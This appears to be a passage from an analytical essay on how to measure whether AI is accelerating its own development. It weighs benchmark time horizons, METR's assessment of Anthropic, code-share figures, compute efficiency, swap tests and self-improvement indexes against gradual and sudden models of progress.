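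Horizons inferred from benchmarks are much longer than those seen in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate for 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

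Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as written, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If nobody could complete a quarter of them, no model could reach 80%. Impossible tasks could explain some of the gap in level, but they explain the slower growth less well unless the mix of tasks also changed. Employees may give better models harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

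The gradual view predicts that each new record on these scales will represent months of progress, with the trend perhaps steepening as AI takes over more research. A single step representing several years of progress, on practical work as well as benchmarks, would be strong evidence against it. The sudden view is harder to test this way because Yudkowsky's version is compatible with smooth trends until shortly before the decisive system.

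### Research speed

A steeper capability trend does not show what caused it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

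The main calculation compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the interval doesn't account for the choice of method. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

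METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

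Without that evidence, readers must rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The slightly more informative private version put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible.

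One doubling of the pace is not enough to show that more doublings are close. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, a pace of 4 in the next period would suggest that the feedback compounds, 2 would suggest a lasting but limited benefit, and 1.5 would suggest that the benefit is fading. Some readers nevertheless think the next doublings are close. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

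By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

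On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements may be accurate. Kavukcuoglu was using the term broadly, to mean AI that helps to build its successors, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. If progress would otherwise have slowed by 30% because ideas were getting harder to find, and AI made up the difference, the trend would look steady. His remark covers about a month more of work than the October report, but he made it in an interview without new measurements, so the report is better evidence about the pace.

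These results suggest that the strength of the acceleration varies across the industry. The gradual view predicts that laboratories will speed up at different times and by growing amounts, with intermediate figures such as 1.3 and 1.9. The sudden view, at least the version that depends on removing the last human step, predicts little change until one laboratory's pace multiplies within a single generation of models. A factor of two over a year fits the gradual view better, though it doesn't exclude a larger change later.

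### The human share of the work

Companies most often describe automation by how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic reported that AI wrote 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. If both figures cover the same code, the 20% that people wrote was 1.6 times their entire earlier output. In that case, AI added a large amount of code that nobody would have written before, as well as taking over existing programming.

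How much this speeds up research depends on how valuable the extra code is. One guess, from a Redwood Research blog post, is that engineers may be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". When AI writes code that engineers previously wouldn't have bothered to write, its share of the code rises without saving them any time.

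Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a higher estimate from the eightfold figure. If new code is as valuable per line as the old, every standard economic model he tries implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though he says others at METR disagree. The main difficulty, raised in a discussion of his note, is that if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of useful code still needs the same amount of that work, their output of useful code can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code now needs much less of the other work, or that much of the new code contributes little. One commenter thought that people could now test more product ideas, but found good ones about as often as before.

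OpenAI measures effort instead of code. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so people supplied roughly a quarter of the total. This too measures research input rather than output, and it would rise if the company ran more agents on unimportant tasks.

DeepMind's figure comes closer to showing how much people are still needed. AI wrote most of the code, but about 88% of the code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure doesn't include how long those changes waited for a person. Removing people could speed up the work considerably if each change waits a day for someone's attention, but would hardly help if a person settles each one in five minutes.

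The most informative measurement would be how long each round of research spends waiting for a person. The gradual view predicts that this time shrinks in stages and that research speeds up as it does. The last-step version of the sudden view predicts a long period in which AI's share of the code rises towards 100% with modest benefits, followed by a very large gain when people stop approving and directing the work. AI's share of the code alone cannot distinguish the two views, because it can reach 99% under either.

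### Progress per unit of compute

A laboratory can improve its models by spending more on computation or by using each unit of it better. Only the second needs new research, so measuring the two separately helps identify a feedback loop in software.

*From AGI to ASI* gives long-run growth of about fourfold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, although a more recent estimate puts efficiency growth at sixfold. Together, the first two figures imply that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two years of growth into one, or 144-fold growth a year. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency still grew threefold, compute would have to grow 48-fold, which METR's finding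 about training compute appears to rule out for Anthropic.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that software progress there has sped up by a factor of two to three. Finding better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as effective. A faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it requires labour to be even more effective, and she roughly estimates a factor of ten. This is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, which would speed up progress more than hiring ten times as many people.

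Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold benefit from internal models. The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because METR found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, given its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

The estimate also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses the model

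software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as effective and research compute stays fixed, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also grows fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute at Anthropic lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%.

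This does not contradict METR's finding about compute, which concerned final training runs, not the experiments before them, but it does affect the forecast. If AI labour causes the acceleration, each better model can increase it almost at once, but if much of it depends on extra experiments, the laboratory has to keep finding money and chips.

Measurements of progress per unit of compute are not precise enough to settle the matter. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. A few methods that work better at larger scale may account for much of the rest, whereas *From AGI to ASI* attributes the gains largely to many small changes.

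Such methods also make it hard to separate the effects of spending from those of better algorithms. Epoch AI's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, and its benefits were not obvious. They became important as models grew. An evaluator who compared algorithms only on small models would have missed the gain, and one who used only large models might have credited a recent breakthrough with gains that came from an old idea and a bigger budget.

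Evaluators should compare old and new methods at several sizes, using the same data. Steady gains from many methods would favour gradual change. A single method that produced several years' worth of progress with equal compute and data would be direct evidence of a discontinuity in algorithms. Anthropic has estimates of its algorithmic progress, but it redacted them along with other evidence.

### Time between model generations

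The length of a generation affects how quickly feedback can act, but release dates are a poor measure of that length. A company can divide one generation into two releases or keep a finished model to itself. Feedback begins when a company uses a new model for its own research, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, notes that companies often do this before releasing the model.

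A better record would contain four dates for each model: the start of its design, the start of its main training run, its first use in research, and the start of work on a successor it helped design. No leading developer publishes such a record, so there is no reliable current measurement.

Even exact dates would need careful interpretation. Suppose that successive generations take 6, 4.6 and 3.6 months in one laboratory and 6, 4.6 and 3.8 months in another. In the first, each generation continues to take 23% less time than the last, so the next two take 2.7 and 2.1 months, and all the generations together, however many followed, would take no more than about 26 months. In the second, the time per generation is approaching a minimum of 2.5 months, so the next two take 3.3 and 3.0 months. After three generations the two series differ by less than a week, and an unexpected delay in one training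 run would hide that difference.

The gradual view predicts that the intervals between model generations will shorten over several generations. A fall from months to days within a single generation would favour the sudden view, provided that the new generations improve the whole model and not just an agent's prompts or tools. If the gains shrink in proportion to the intervals, the company has only divided the same progress into more steps.

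### Repeated swap tests

A swap test comes closest to measuring feedback directly. An earlier and a later improver work on identical systems with the same budget, so a larger budget cannot explain better results from the later improver, as it could in a capability trend.

To detect a change of pace, a laboratory could keep its last four research systems and have each one improve copies of the same small model. Average gains of 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points would show that the systems are improving steadily. Gains of 5, 6, 7.5 and 10 would suggest compounding, while 5, 5, 5 and 20 would suggest a jump. The laboratory should repeat the series with a stronger starting model, because a system may be good only at fixing obvious faults.

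The main obstacle is noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, at the usual 5% level of significance, experimenters need roughly

16 × (s/d)²

runs on each side, where s is the standard deviation between repeated runs. If s is 5 points, a difference of 6 points takes about 11 runs on each side, and a difference of 2 points takes 100. Weco's test of AIDE² had three. With leading models, a full series would cost far too much, so laboratories would have to use small models and then check a few of the results at full size.

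Nobody has published a series of this kind. The closest evidence is the four matched comparisons that Chen and colleagues found, which had mixed results, and related tests such as Epoch's attempt to have models invent a training method. Companies that keep their old models could run a small series now. The results would be more useful than another year of code-share figures because they would be direct evidence of whether each improver is better than the last.

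### Indexes of self-improvement

OpenAI has not disclosed the full weighting of its self-improvement index, and the weights could determine whether a new model's rise looks like a jump or a small increase.

Suppose an index covers engineering and research judgement, and a new model raises the engineering score from 50 to 80 and the judgement score from 30 to 32. If engineering has 90% of the weight, the index rises by about 27 points, from 48 to 75. If judgement has 90%, the index rises by only about 5 points for the same two models, from 32 to 37. Weak judgement has held back today's research agents more often than any other weakness, so outsiders need to know how much weight the index gives it.

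OpenAI could make the index much more informative by publishing the separate scores, even if it kept the test questions secret. It should also continue to test old and new models with the same version of the index, since adding an easier task or changing how the tasks are weighted could produce an apparent jump even if the models hadn't improved.

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* measures how well models do language-model research on their own. It compares their results with published methods and with the work of people and leading models, which makes the scores easier to interpret. Like OpenAI's index, it does not measure recursive improvement itself.

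### Why the same evidence can leave experts divided

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. The experts disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. In its findings, published in January 2026, CSET attributes this to different assumptions about how AI research works and warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement.

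People can accept METR's result that Anthropic's pace has doubled and still disagree about what will happen next. Those who think research depends mainly on human judgement can expect the pace to level off once AI has taken over the routine work, while those who think it depends mainly on the amount of skilled labour can expect another doubling soon. Both groups could have predicted the first doubling, so it gives neither much reason to change their minds.

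Their assumptions also affect what the figure means, because the tighter someone thinks the compute bottleneck is, the more effective they must think AI has already made researchers. Suppose that software progress has become three times as fast with no extra compute for experiments. If progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.8, labour has become about 4 times as effective. Lower powers mean a tighter bottleneck, and labour has become 9 times as effective if the power is 0.5 and about 39 times if it is 0.3.

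Experts can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect the next measurement to show. The two people in the example disagree about the pace a year from now, and about what would happen if a laboratory doubled its AI labour without adding research compute. The second question needs an experiment, because AI labour and research compute usually grow together in ordinary company data.

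CSET still considers more systematic data worthwhile, since the public now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It also warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. That is a reason to look at several measurements together, as in the table below.

| Combination of readings | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Capability trends keep their old slope, AI does more of the work, and later improvers have no growing advantage in swap tests | Gradual change at a steady pace |
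| Several developers' trends steepen, progress per unit of compute speeds up, and the time spent waiting for people falls in stages | Gradual change with acceleration, partly from better research |
| The same, and later improvers gain a larger advantage with each swap test while generations get shorter | Acceleration that feeds on itself |
| Trends steepen, but software progress is no faster once evaluators allow for extra research compute | Acceleration from spending |
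| One model lands several years above trend on practical work as well as benchmarks, with no intermediate model inside the company | A discontinuity in capability |
| People leave the research loop and its pace multiplies within one generation, with similar compute | A discontinuity in the pace of research |
| A public release lands years above trend, but internal records show regular steps | Gradual change that outsiders could not see |
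| One model lands a few months above trend | Undecided: a larger training run or a good fit to the benchmarks could explain it |
| AI's share of code rises, or an index with undisclosed weights goes up, while research speed is unknown | Undecided |
| All trends are smooth, but people still choose the research directions | Undecided about what happens when they stop |
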